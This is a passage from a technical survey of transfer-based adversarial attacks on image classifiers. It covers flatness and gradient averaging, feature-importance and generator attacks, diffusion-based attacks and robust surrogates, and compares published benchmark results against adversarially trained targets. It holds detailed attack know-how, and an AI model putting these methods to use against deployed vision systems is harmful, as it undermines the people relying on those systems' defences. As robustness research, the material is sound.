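Wang and colleagues list flat maxima among the things that tend to improve transfer, and new attacks still build on the idea. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack*, Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025) accept that adversarial images in flat regions transfer better, but argue that earlier attacks neglected the direction of the perturbation. But in *Transferability Bound Theory*, Fan and colleagues (2024) derive a bound on transfer and conclude that making an adversarial image flatter does not necessarily make it transfer better.

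Flatness can fail to help an attack transfer. Suppose the surrogate relies only on the texture of an animal's fur and the target only on its outline. A perturbation that completely replaces the texture could sit in the middle of a wide, flat region of high loss on the surrogate and still leave the target's answer unchanged. Flatness describes how the loss responds to small changes in the image on one network, while transfer depends on what happens when the network changes. Flatness therefore helps predict transfer only if the two networks' losses resemble slightly shifted versions of each other.

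Attacks like PGN and MEF seek flatness but also average or sample gradients from neighbouring points, so their success doesn't show whether flatness itself helps. Two other attacks in the benchmark help separate the two effects. GNP penalises the gradient norm, and its description mentions no random neighbours. GRA averages gradients over random neighbours and penalises gradient signs that keep flipping, but has no explicit flatness term.

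| Attack | VGG-16 | HGD | AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 57.9 | 17.9 | 40.6 |
| GNP (flatness penalty) | 68.9 | 25.5 | 41.2 |
| GRA (neighbour averaging) | 84.6 | 73.6 | 49.7 |
| PGN (both) | 88.7 | 75.2 | 49.0 |

GRA improves on MI almost as much as PGN does, while GNP improves on it far less. That suggests averaging matters more than the penalty, although the attacks may use different numbers of gradients and neighbourhoods of different sizes.

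Even this comparison can't rule out flatness, since averaging favours it indirectly. For small independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ at each pixel value,

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\hat L(x'+u)\big] \;\approx\; \hat L(x') + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all the pixel directions. At a peak these are negative, and the sharper the peak, the more it loses in the average. An attack on the averaged loss therefore prefers broad peaks without having any term for them. To show that flatness itself causes transfer, an experiment would have to compare images with the same surrogate loss, perturbation size and number of gradients, but different flatness. The current evidence supports averaging over neighbours as a practical method and leaves the causal claim open.

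### Why better generalisation can miss robust networks

Averaging gradients works by removing whatever is specific to one surrogate at one input point. What remains is common to standard networks, so it helps only to the extent that the target shares it.

The gradient formula makes this limit explicit. Let the surrogate's gradient be $\hat g = s + n$, where $s$ has length 1 and is the part that standard networks share, and $n$ is noise specific to the surrogate, perpendicular to $s$ and to the target's gradient $g$. If $c$ is the cosine between $s$ and $g$, then averaging $N$ gradients with independent noise gives

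$$\cos(\hat g, g) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \|n\|_2^2 / N}}$$

As $N$ grows, this rises towards $c$ and stops there. No number of copies can take it higher.

In the next table, the noise has length 3, the budget is 4/255, and $c$ is 0.5 for a standard target and 0.05 for a robust one. The gradient norms are 400 and 40, as in the earlier invented example, and the cosine is used in place of the share of the maximal effect.

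| Gradients averaged | Rise in loss, standard target | Rise in loss, robust target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 0.026 |
| No limit | 3.1 | 0.031 |

Averaging roughly triples the rise in loss on both the standard and the robust target. For an image that starts at 70% confidence, the label can't change until the loss rises by 0.34. The standard target's loss rises by more than that even without averaging, while the robust target's rises by less than a tenth of it even with averaging.

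This calculation simplifies the real attacks. At a perturbation size of 16/255 the loss is not linear, and transformations or heavy noise can change the shared direction $s$ as well as reduce $n$, which may be how OPS gains more than the others. Still, the calculation matches the pattern in the benchmark, where attacks gain a lot on VGG-16, Swin and HGD but little on AT. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) makes a related criticism about transfer in general, that attacks using neighbours, flatness or input changes remain constrained by the surrogate's gradients. To get a larger $c$ against a robust target, an attacker needs gradients that depend on the features the target uses, and an ordinary surrogate provides few such gradients.

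## Attacking intermediate features and training perturbation generators

An attacker limited to an ordinary surrogate can also change what the attack disrupts. Feature attacks distort the output of one of the surrogate's middle layers instead of raising the loss on its final prediction. Generator attacks train a second network to produce the perturbations, sometimes also to distort a middle layer. Both transfer very well between undefended networks, but they raise success rates by only a few percentage points against adversarially trained ones.

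### Why a middle layer

Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly the image matches a learned pattern at each position. Early layers respond to edges and colours, middle layers to textures, and late layers to whole objects. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) argue that middle layers are the most useful to attack because different networks learn similar textures. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two layers agree on which images are similar. A middle layer of VGG-16 and one of DenseNet-121 score 0.79, while the last layers they compared score 0.45.

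Some earlier layers are just as similar, with scores up to 0.83 between ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, so similarity can't be the whole reason. Nakka and Salzmann add that disrupting early layers takes a larger perturbation. Middle layers are therefore a compromise between features that a small perturbation can change and features that other networks share.

Let $\hat h(x)$ be the surrogate's features at the chosen layer. The simplest feature attack pushes them as far as possible from their clean values:

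$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\hat h(x+\delta) - \hat h(x)\big\|_2^2$$

This distance is smallest on the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly altered image. A bigger weakness is that any change increases the loss, even one that makes the correct label more likely.

### Weighting features by importance

The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) corrects this by changing mainly the features that support the correct label. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, first make 30 copies of the clean image and black out a random 30% of the pixels in each. For each copy, they compute how the correct label's logit $\hat z_y$ changes with each feature. They then add up these gradients and scale the total to length 1:

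$$w = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{30} \frac{\partial \hat z_y(x \odot M_n)}{\partial \hat h}$$

Here $M_n$ is a random mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $C$ does the scaling. Masking destroys fine detail but leaves the object recognisable, so gradients that depend on the detail vary between copies and largely cancel. The attack then takes ten momentum steps to minimise

$$\sum_j w_j\, \hat h_j(x^{adv})$$

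which lowers features with positive weights and raises those with negative ones.

Suppose three features have clean values of 4, 2 and 3 and weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 0. The weighted sum is 2.0. Raising or lowering the first feature by 2 produces the same feature distance, but raising it increases the weighted sum to 3.6, while lowering it reduces the sum to 0.4. FIA minimizes this sum, so it favors lowering the feature. Changing the third feature has no effect on the sum because its weight is 0.

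The weights stay fixed during the attack, so FIA in effect replaces everything above the chosen layer with a linear function. This removes the part most specific to the surrogate, which may explain much of FIA's gain. With an Inception v3 surrogate and a ResNet-152 target, MI succeeds on 29.7% of images, an attack on plain feature distance on 31.8%, and FIA on 64.9%. With a VGG-16 surrogate and an Inception-ResNet v2 target, the plain feature distance attack does worse than MI (57.1% compared with 74.6%), and FIA succeeds on 92.3%.

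Later attacks mostly change the weights. Neuron attribution (NAA) averages gradients along a path of images leading to the original, instead of over masked copies. The black-box feature attack (BFA) computes its weights from the intermediate images that an iterated attack produces. It uses these weights to reduce the influence of features specific to the surrogate, and its loss treats positive and negative weights separately. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BFA outscores FIA by 82.3% to 33.1% on Swin, but only by 44.6% to 41.1% on the adversarially trained network.

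### The effect of layer choice

Zhao and colleagues tried each block of a ResNet-50 and found that attacking the third of its five stages always worked best. Attacking the last stage worked much worse than attacking the early ones. Wang, Guo and colleagues chose the equivalent point in a ResNet-152, while Nakka and Salzmann got their best results one stage deeper. For a given surrogate, the best layer hardly depended on the target, so an attacker can find it using other downloaded networks as test targets.

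FIA seems sensitive to its settings. In the evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, who ran it for 50 steps, it fools an undefended vision transformer on 61.8% of images. In the ten-step benchmark, it does so on only 12.6%, slightly below MI. The best amount of masking also depends on whether the target is defended, which a real attacker may not know. Wang, Guo and colleagues black out 30% of pixels for undefended models but 10% for defended ones.

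In the FIA paper's own tests, FIA with a VGG-16 surrogate succeeds on 70.8% of images against the defended model IncRes-v2ens, compared with 45.0% for MI. But all five defended targets in the paper are early Inception networks with one-step or ensemble adversarial training, which is a much weaker defense than PGD training.

### How an attacker trains a generator

A perturbation generator is a network $G$ that takes a clean image and outputs an altered one. During training, the attacker clips each output to the perturbation budget, passes it to a frozen surrogate classifier, and adjusts the generator's weights to increase a loss. After training, the attacker can alter a new image with one pass through the generator, without computing gradients.

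The main differences between generators are in the loss. GAP, the earliest of those that Zhao and colleagues tested, uses ordinary cross-entropy. The cross-domain attack (CDA) uses a relativistic version, which applies cross-entropy to the change in the logits:

$$-\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat z(x^{adv}) - \hat z(x)\big)_y$$

The relativistic loss rewards lowering the correct label's logit relative to how the other logits change. It also gives a strong training signal on confidently classified images. If the surrogate gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to that label's logit has a magnitude of only 0.01. The relativistic loss is computed from the difference between the perturbed and clean images' logits, which starts at zero. All thousand labels then have equal probability, so the gradient has a magnitude of 0.999.

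Nakka and Salzmann's generator uses the feature distance described above, averaged over the training images. Zhao and colleagues list it as GAPF, and Wang and colleagues as LTP. Nakka and Salzmann also ran PGD with this loss to see whether the generator itself mattered. At a budget of 10/255, ten-step PGD changed the label on 41.8% of images on average across pairs of different networks, compared with 86.8% for the generator. PGD can exploit quirks of a single image, whereas a generator has to find patterns that disrupt the features of almost any image. Ten steps may also have been too few for PGD, so the gap probably overstates the generator's advantage.

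This also explains why the perturbations look like textures. A texture filter responds to a pattern repeated over many pixels, and unrelated changes to neighbouring pixels mostly cancel out in its response. Nakka and Salzmann found that their generator's output repeats the patterns that the most disrupted filters detect. This output looks smoother and more like part of a picture than PGD's noise, though it doesn't resemble an object. Zhao and colleagues found that networks often label images from feature and generator attacks as richly textured things such as "brain coral" or "jigsaw puzzle".

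*NAT* (2025) reports that a loss computed over a whole layer mostly disrupts a few neurons that represent similar concepts, and proposes training a separate generator for each chosen neuron. The attacker can then try images from several generators on the target, which raises the success rate considerably within ten queries. Trying several images this way relies on feedback from the target, so it is no longer a strict transfer attack.

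### Results on standard and robust networks

The table gives results from Zhao and colleagues at 16/255, in percent, with net effects in percentage points. The adversarially trained network has a clean error of 22.2%. The two generators were trained on a ResNet-152, while the other attacks used a ResNet-50, so small differences between the generators and the other attacks mean little.

| Attack | DenseNet-121, undefended | Vision transformer, undefended | Adversarially trained | Net effect on the adversarially trained network |
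|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 21.2 | 22.1 | −0.1 |
| FIA | 97.5 | 61.8 | 25.1 | 2.9 |
| NAA | 96.7 | 55.0 | 24.8 | 2.6 |
| CDA | 99.2 | 82.1 | 26.0 | 3.8 |
| GAPF | 99.6 | 72.5 | 23.4 | 1.2 |

GAPF fools DenseNet-121 on all but about 20 of the 5,000 images, but its net effect on the adversarially trained network is only about 1.2 points. AA, an older attack that moves an image's features towards those of another image, does worse than PGD on DenseNet-121, at 61.8%, but its net effect on the adversarially trained network is 2.7 points, more than twice GAPF's. Success on undefended networks is evidently a poor guide to which of these attacks will do better against adversarial training.

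The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows the same contrast. LTP's success rate is 99.8% on VGG-16, 97.3% on the purifier HGD and 41.1% on the adversarially trained network, where it is 1.4 points above plain I-FGSM and slightly below DI. That network's error rate on clean images is unknown, so it is unclear how much of the 41.1% the attack caused.

Nakka and Salzmann had already reported this failure in 2021, measuring it as the increase in error over clean images. In their experiment with a perturbation limit of 16/255, they used SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, as the surrogate. They also blurred the perturbations when attacking adversarially trained targets.

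| Defence | Clean error | GAP, net effect | CDA, net effect | LTP, net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 19.5 | 33.1 | 31.4 | 43.9 |
| Ensemble adversarial training, average of three networks | 24.6 | 27.2 | 25.6 | 33.7 |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 51.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 53.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

LTP is the best of the three on HGD and the ensemble-trained networks but the worst on the PGD-trained one. Nakka and Salzmann respond that the last two defences make too many mistakes on clean images to be practical. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain why the attack fails. LTP overturned at least 55% of HGD's correct predictions and possibly as few as 7% of the PGD-trained network's.

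### Shared features that robust networks don't share

The argument for attacking middle layers relies on similarities between networks with standard training, including the pairs that scored 0.79 and 0.83. These similarities do not show that an adversarially trained network's middle layer reacts to the same perturbations.

A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the target's features by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those features with respect to the pixels. A feature attack chooses $\delta$ to make $\hat J\delta$ large, where $\hat J$ is the same matrix for the surrogate. If both networks detect a texture from the same faint pattern, $J\delta$ will be large too. But a robust network may have no filter for that texture, or its filter may need a stronger pattern than the perturbation budget allows. In either case, the attack uses its budget on a change that barely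 affects the target's features.

The attack results alone can't distinguish between these two explanations. A first step would be to measure how far the perturbation moves the activations in the robust network's own middle layer, and compare that with the effect of a perturbation built directly on that layer.

### Training costs and visible changes

Nakka and Salzmann trained their generator for one pass over ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, which took about 80,000 updates. But success levelled off at around 5,000 images, so an attacker can use far less data. The images also don't have to come from ImageNet. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and a budget of 10/255, a generator trained on comics changed other networks' predicted labels on 91.0% of images, compared with 94.9% for one trained on ImageNet. Chest X-rays were too different, and a generator trained on them reached only 50.6%.

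Generators rely heavily on a large perturbation budget. When Zhao and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255, CDA's success rate on DenseNet-121 fell from 99.2% to 45.4%, below PGD's 53.9%. GAPF still reached 93.5% on DenseNet-121, but its success rate on the vision transformer fell from 72.5% to 22.9%.

Their perturbations are also easier to see. Based on image-quality figures from Zhao and colleagues, the typical change to a pixel value under a limit of 16/255 is about 10 levels for PGD, 12 for FIA, 14 for GAPF and nearly 16 for CDA. LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look by comparing a network's features, is 0.175 for PGD, 0.225 for FIA, 0.250 for GAPF and 0.337 for CDA. Ten graduate students compared 3,000 pairs of attacked images and rated the generators' images worst in quality. Smooth perturbations can therefore be easier to see than noisy ones under the same $\ell_\infty$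 limit.

A defender could recognise these attacks in other ways. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 24 attacks had altered an image, and it was right every time for images made by the generators. Networks also labelled almost all of CDA's images "harp", so a defender checking a log of predictions would soon notice the repeated label.

### Attacks through diffusion models

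Some newer attacks use a pretrained image generator to keep the altered image looking natural. For example, DiffAttack (unrelated to the attack on purifiers of the same name) manipulates the latent code of a diffusion model. In the benchmark, it scores 51.3% on VGG-16, about half of LTP's score, but 45.7% on the adversarially trained network, 4.6 points more than LTP. DSVA, which trains a generator on features from self-supervised vision transformers, scores 42.5% on that network.

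The highest scores come from Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*. Their attack, LTA, uses the part of Stable Diffusion that compresses an image into a small code $z$ and decodes it again. It changes the code over 150 steps to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[\hat L(T(\mathrm{Dec}(z)))\big] - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; |\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon\big)$$

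where $T$ is a random resize and crop. The decoder turns small changes in the code into broad changes in the image, and the attack also blurs the change to the code every ten steps. On an adversarially trained network, LTA scores 57.6% from a ResNet-50 and 74.4% from a VGG-16, compared with 44.8% and 44.2% for BFA. Shaar and colleagues describe the target as ensemble-trained, but attacks that also appear in the benchmark score within a point of their results there, so it is probably the same network.

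These scores aren't comparable with others at 16/255, because the second term penalizes exceeding the budget but doesn't prevent it. With $\lambda = 10$, exceeding it by ten levels at every pixel adds 0.39 to the penalty, which a modest rise in the surrogate's loss can offset. The reported image quality implies a typical change of about 20 levels, above the limit of 16. Encoding and decoding the image without any attack already changes it by about 13 levels.

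LTA's changes are also often noticeable. Eight participants judged 19.0% of its images to be unmodified, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's and 91.5% of clean images. LTA's 57.6% from a ResNet-50 is also below the 60.9% that OPS reaches in the benchmark, apparently against the same network. Its result from VGG-16 is more striking, but clipping the finished images to 16/255 and retesting them would show how much of that result depends on the extra perturbation budget.

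## Crafting the attack on a robust or retrained surrogate

Feature attacks and generators still take their gradients from an ordinary network, so they mainly disrupt features that ordinary networks use. An attacker can also replace that network with an adversarially trained one, whose gradients should point towards the larger, more stable patterns that other adversarially trained classifiers rely on. Robust networks of different architectures also respond to fairly similar image features.

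Crafting the attack on a robust or retrained surrogate produces some of the largest gains against adversarially trained targets, though the size of the gain varies between studies from a few percent of images to most of them. The same surrogates can do much worse against ordinary targets.

### Slightly robust sources

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer and colleagues ran the same targeted attack on ten ResNet-50 surrogates, one standard and nine adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.01 to 5. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, and chose a wrong label for each. The attack combined DI, TI and momentum and ran for 300 steps at 16/255. It maximised the chosen label's logit instead of using cross-entropy, whose gradient fades once the surrogate is confident in that label. The table gives the percentage of images that each target model assigned to the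 chosen label. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

| Target | Standard source | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50, second version | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| Vision transformer | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by only about a fifteenth of one brightness level. Training the surrogate against such small perturbations still raised the attack's success rate on the vision transformer from 3.9% to 33.4%.

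The best training budget for convolutional targets was about 0.1, and larger budgets reduced success. The best budget for transformers was higher. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source does not use many of the fragile features that standard targets depend on, so its perturbations do not change them. A slightly robust source would still use enough of these features for its perturbations to affect every standard network.

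The best loss also depends on the source. With a source trained at a budget of 0.1, the logit loss beat cross-entropy on every target. With a source trained at a budget of 1, cross-entropy did better on seven of the eight convolutional targets, including VGG-16, where it reached 69.3%. All the sources were ResNet-50s, so the best budget for another architecture could differ.

The pattern changed when the targets were adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. Perturbations from a standard source did not transfer to them, even though a budget of 16/255 allows far larger changes than those used in their training. Success kept rising as the source became more robust, instead of peaking at a small training budget. Springer and colleagues show this rise only in a graph, so other studies give a better idea of its size.

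### The trade-off between smoothness and alignment

Zhang and colleagues found a similar peak for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Success rates rose when they trained the surrogate with a small adversarial budget and fell when they used a large one. They attribute the peak to their finding that, as the budget grows, the surrogate's gradients keep getting less aligned with those of standard networks after the curvature of its loss has levelled off.

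Low curvature helps because a gradient that changes slowly stays useful over the whole perturbation. As an invented example, suppose that a small training budget doubles this benefit and reduces alignment by a fifth. If the two effects multiply, the attack becomes $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ times as effective. If a large budget raises the benefit to only 2.2 times its original value and reduces alignment by two thirds, the attack drops to about 0.7 times its original effectiveness. The attack's effectiveness therefore shows the same rise and fall as the training budget grows.

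Training a surrogate with a large adversarial budget makes it very smooth, but attacks crafted on it transfer worse to standard networks. This qualifies an earlier finding by Demontis and colleagues that attacks transfer better, on average, from surrogates that are more strongly regularised and therefore smoother.

The trade-off between smoothness and alignment depends on the target. Making a surrogate more robust moves its gradients away from those of a standard target but should move them towards those of a robust one, so an attacker facing a robust target can gain both. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of robust targets agreed better with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard surrogates, even when the models had very different architectures and sizes.

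### Getting smoothness without adversarial training

The lower bound on transfer that motivated Zhang and colleagues contains both smoothness and alignment, but it doesn't show an attacker how to get both. Since they blame the loss of alignment on training with perturbed images, they looked for ways to smooth a surrogate using clean images alone. One is input gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty to ordinary training:

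$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2\Big]$$

To a first approximation, adversarial training also penalises the size of the input gradient, but unlike an explicit gradient penalty, it requires the network to classify altered images.

The other main ingredient is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

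$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta+v,x,y)\Big]$$

SAM has the same form as adversarial training, but perturbs the weights instead of the image. In each update, it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

Zhang and colleagues found that penalising the input gradient smoothed the loss faster and more reliably than SAM did. But SAM produced gradients that agreed better with those of other networks, and the smoother surrogates did not always transfer better than SAM's. To get both benefits, they combined SAM with the input gradient penalty, and also with a penalty on how fast the logits change with the image. The combined surrogates transferred better than existing ones and also worked against three commercial image-recognition services.

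The remedy is designed mainly for targets trained on ordinary images. When the target is robust, close agreement between the surrogate and standard networks is the wrong aim. Input regularisation might still help, because it changes the surrogate in roughly the same way as adversarial training. SAM aligns the surrogate better with standard networks, so there is little reason to expect it to help much against a robust target.

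### RFA and other modified surrogates

Zhao and colleagues tested surrogates with two levels of robustness, calling the attack RFA (robust feature-guided attack). The less robust surrogate was trained with the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1 that had worked best for convolutional targets. The more robust one was trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the same as the main adversarially trained target.

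They also tested four attacks that modify the surrogate without making it adversarially robust. SGM gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. LinBP treats the network's activation function as linear when it computes gradients. IAA tunes the smoothness of the activations and the weight of the skip connections. DSM trains a new surrogate on mixed images, using another network's output probabilities as labels.

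The first two result columns give success rates in percent at 16/255, and the last two give net effects in percentage points.

| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer | DiffPure, net | Adversarially trained, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, plain PGD | 79.6 | 21.2 | 4.8 | −0.1 |
| SGM | 79.1 | 31.8 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| LinBP | 98.1 | 40.0 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| IAA | 99.5 | 50.2 | 12.3 | 0.8 |
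| DSM | 95.7 | 27.3 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| RFA, $\ell_2$ budget 0.1 | 99.1 | 63.1 | 35.5 | 2.6 |
| RFA, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 77.7 | 73.3 | 61.1 | 39.8 |

The strongly robust surrogate scores 62.0% on the adversarially trained target, whose clean error is 22.2%. The share of correct predictions it overturned is therefore at least

$$\frac{62.0-22.2}{100-22.2} = \frac{39.8}{77.8} \approx 51\%$$

By the same calculation, it overturned at least 43% of correct predictions on the target that also denoises features. The slightly robust surrogate overturned at least 3% on each target, so a little robustness in the surrogate is not enough against these targets. The two surrogates were trained under different norms and with very different budgets, so this comparison doesn't show how robust a surrogate needs to be.

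Part of RFA's success could come from changing the pixels more. Image-quality figures from Zhao and colleagues imply that it typically changes them by about 15 levels with the strongly robust surrogate, compared with 10 for PGD. But the generator CDA changes pixels by nearly 16 levels and has a net effect of only 3.8 points on the same target, so the type of pattern must matter too.

DSM uses both softened labels and mixed images, which Zhang and colleagues found made surrogates worse, yet it beats the standard surrogate by 16 points on DenseNet-121. The reason may be that its soft labels come from a trained network and so reflect which classes look alike, whereas ordinary label softening spreads probability over the wrong classes regardless of the image. The different datasets and architectures may also explain the conflicting results.

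Attacks crafted on strongly robust surrogates need a large perturbation limit. When Zhao and colleagues halved the limit to 8/255, the strongly robust surrogate's score fell from 77.7% to 22.7% on DenseNet-121 and from 73.3% to 17.6% on the vision transformer. The slightly robust surrogate's score on DenseNet-121 fell only from 99.1% to 92.9%. Zhao and colleagues point out that the strongly robust surrogate was trained to resist perturbations of 8/255. Training had therefore already removed many of the weaknesses that an attacker could exploit within that limit.

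### Matching the data's gradient

The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) retrains the surrogate differently. It assumes that an image statistically unlike its class should fool any good classifier. The attack therefore needs to change the image in the direction that most quickly makes it unlikely for its class. An ordinary surrogate's gradient may not point that way, so DRA fine-tunes the surrogate to align its gradient more closely with that direction.

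If $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability density of real images with label $y$, fine-tuning tries to bring $-\nabla_x L$ close to $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$. Nobody knows the true density, but a technique called score matching avoids the need for it. Under mild conditions, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|-\nabla_x L - \nabla_x \log p(x\mid y)\big\|_2^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)\Big] + \text{constant}$$

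where $H$ is again the loss's Hessian. Everything on the right except the constant depends only on the surrogate and on samples of real images. The first term penalises steep gradients, as input regularisation does. The second rewards a loss that curves upwards around real images, so that moving away from them tends to raise it.

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DRA causes the adversarially trained network to misclassify 70.8% of images, compared with 60.9% for OPS and 39.7% for plain I-FGSM. The network still classifies 29.2% of images correctly under DRA, about half the 60.3% under I-FGSM.

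This suggests that a surrogate can become useful against a robust target without being adversarially trained. The evidence comes from one target, trained with a fast, low-compute method. Testing DRA on the PGD-trained target used by Zhao and colleagues would show whether it can match RFA. IAA is also designed to push images away from the data distribution, and its net effect on that target is only 0.8 points. But IAA only tunes a few settings of an existing network, while DRA retrains the weights.

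### Robust surrogates at 4/255

Djilani and colleagues used a much smaller budget to compare their standard WideResNet-101-2 with the robust version from RobustBench. One of their attacks, Ghost, randomly rescales the surrogate's skip connections at each step, so each gradient comes from a slightly different network.

Each cell in the three attack columns gives the percentage of labels changed at 4/255, first with the standard surrogate and then with the robust one. The last column gives AutoAttack's white-box success rate.

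| Target | MI-FGSM | Ghost | LGV | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 51.6 / 16.0 | 49.4 / 18.0 | 87.4 / 81.3 | – |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 1.0 / 12.4 | 1.1 / 14.2 | 2.2 / 2.8 | 50.5 |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.6 / 9.7 | 0.5 / 9.2 | 1.1 / 1.6 | 26.0 |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.5 / 8.9 | 0.5 / 8.2 | 1.1 / 1.6 | 26.0 |
| Blend of a robust and a standard network | 2.0 / 7.6 | 1.7 / 6.7 | 2.6 / 4.9 | 25.5 |

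Replacing the standard surrogate with a robust one raises Ghost's success rate on Swin-L from 0.53% to 8.16%. More than 90% of the labels still stay the same, partly because even AutoAttack, with white-box access, changes only 26.0% of them at this budget. Ghost achieves almost a third of that white-box rate with the robust surrogate and about 2% of that rate with the standard one.

Against the standard ResNet-50, robust surrogates do 35 percentage points worse on average across eleven attacks, two of which also query the target.

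LGV helps test whether the gain comes from robustness. It trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before the attack, and Djilani and colleagues found that this destroyed the surrogate's robustness. Ten LGV versions of the robust network had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten Ghost versions averaged 51.5%. Although the LGV versions came from the same robust network, they were good surrogates for the standard target and poor ones for the robust targets. The extra training may have changed other things too, but this is strong evidence that the advantage comes from robustness rather than the architecture or starting weights. An attacker who fine-tunes a robust surrogate should therefore check its robustness afterwards.

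The blended network is the most vulnerable of the four robust targets to MI-FGSM and Ghost attacks crafted on the standard surrogate, but the least vulnerable to those crafted on the robust one. Under LGV, which removes the surrogate's robustness, it is the most vulnerable with either surrogate. This supports the suspicion that the network's standard component made it vulnerable to ordinary transfer attacks.

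### Surrogates and targets with the same training

*Defense That Attacks*, by Awad and colleagues, reports much larger effects. They trained 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers, all with free adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 2/255. This method uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and repeats each batch of images four times.

For the transfer test they built images on four small architectures and showed them to eight larger ones, using standard and adversarially trained versions of each. The attack was momentum integrated gradients (MIG) at 16/255. MIG replaces the gradient at the current image with

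$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial f\big(\tfrac{k}{20}\,x\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $f$ is the surrogate's output. It averages gradients over 20 copies of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, multiplies the average by the pixel value, and then applies momentum.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on 2,000 images. The figures in brackets, calculated from the clean accuracies, are lower bounds on the share of correct predictions that the attack made wrong.

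| Images | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| Attacked, standard surrogates | 32.9 (58%) | 48.1 (25%) |
| Attacked, adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6 (66%) | 13.2 (80%) |

The robust version of the surrogate did better than the standard version in all 32 pairs of architectures when the target was adversarially trained, and in 27 when the target was standard. The five exceptions include DenseNet-121 attacking DenseNet-201 and a small vision transformer attacking a larger one, so a standard surrogate can still be better if it closely resembles the target. Architecture also affected transfer between robust models. Attacks from robust convolutional surrogates reduced the accuracy of robust convolutional targets to 9.0%, while attacks from the robust transformer surrogate reduced it to 23.8%.

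Awad and colleagues attribute the strong transfer to shared features. In their ostrich example, the pixels that most influence a robust DenseNet-121 outline the head, body and legs, while those that most influence a standard one lie in the feathers and background. This agrees with earlier evidence on features, but a few chosen images are not enough to confirm the explanation.

### Why the two studies disagree

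Djilani and colleagues found that robust surrogates help attacks modestly against robust targets but weaken them against standard ones, whereas Awad and colleagues found that they help greatly against robust targets and slightly against standard ones.

This table shows results for robust targets, including those of Zhao and colleagues. All figures are percentages. The accuracy column gives the target's robustness to white-box attacks at 4/255. For the Ghost attack on Swin-L and ResNet-18, the last two columns give the share of labels changed. In the other rows, they give the minimum share of correct predictions overturned.

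| Target | Attack budget | Accuracy under white-box attack | Standard surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, Djilani and colleagues | 4/255 | 59.6 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-18, Djilani and colleagues | 4/255 | 25.3 | 1.1 | 14.2 |
| PGD-trained network, Zhao and colleagues | 16/255 | not reported | 0 | 51 |
| Average of eight, Awad and colleagues | 16/255 | 16.0 | 25 | 80 |

The attack budget must account for much of the difference. A transfer attack can't beat the best white-box attack, and at 4/255 AutoAttack changes only 26% of Swin-L's labels and 51% of ResNet-18's, so no surrogate is likely to bring a transfer attack at that budget close to 80%. Djilani and colleagues used only standard surrogates at larger budgets, so how far the robust surrogate's results would rise at 16/255 is unknown. Zhao and colleagues tested robust surrogates at two budgets, but their results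 at 8/255 cover only undefended targets.

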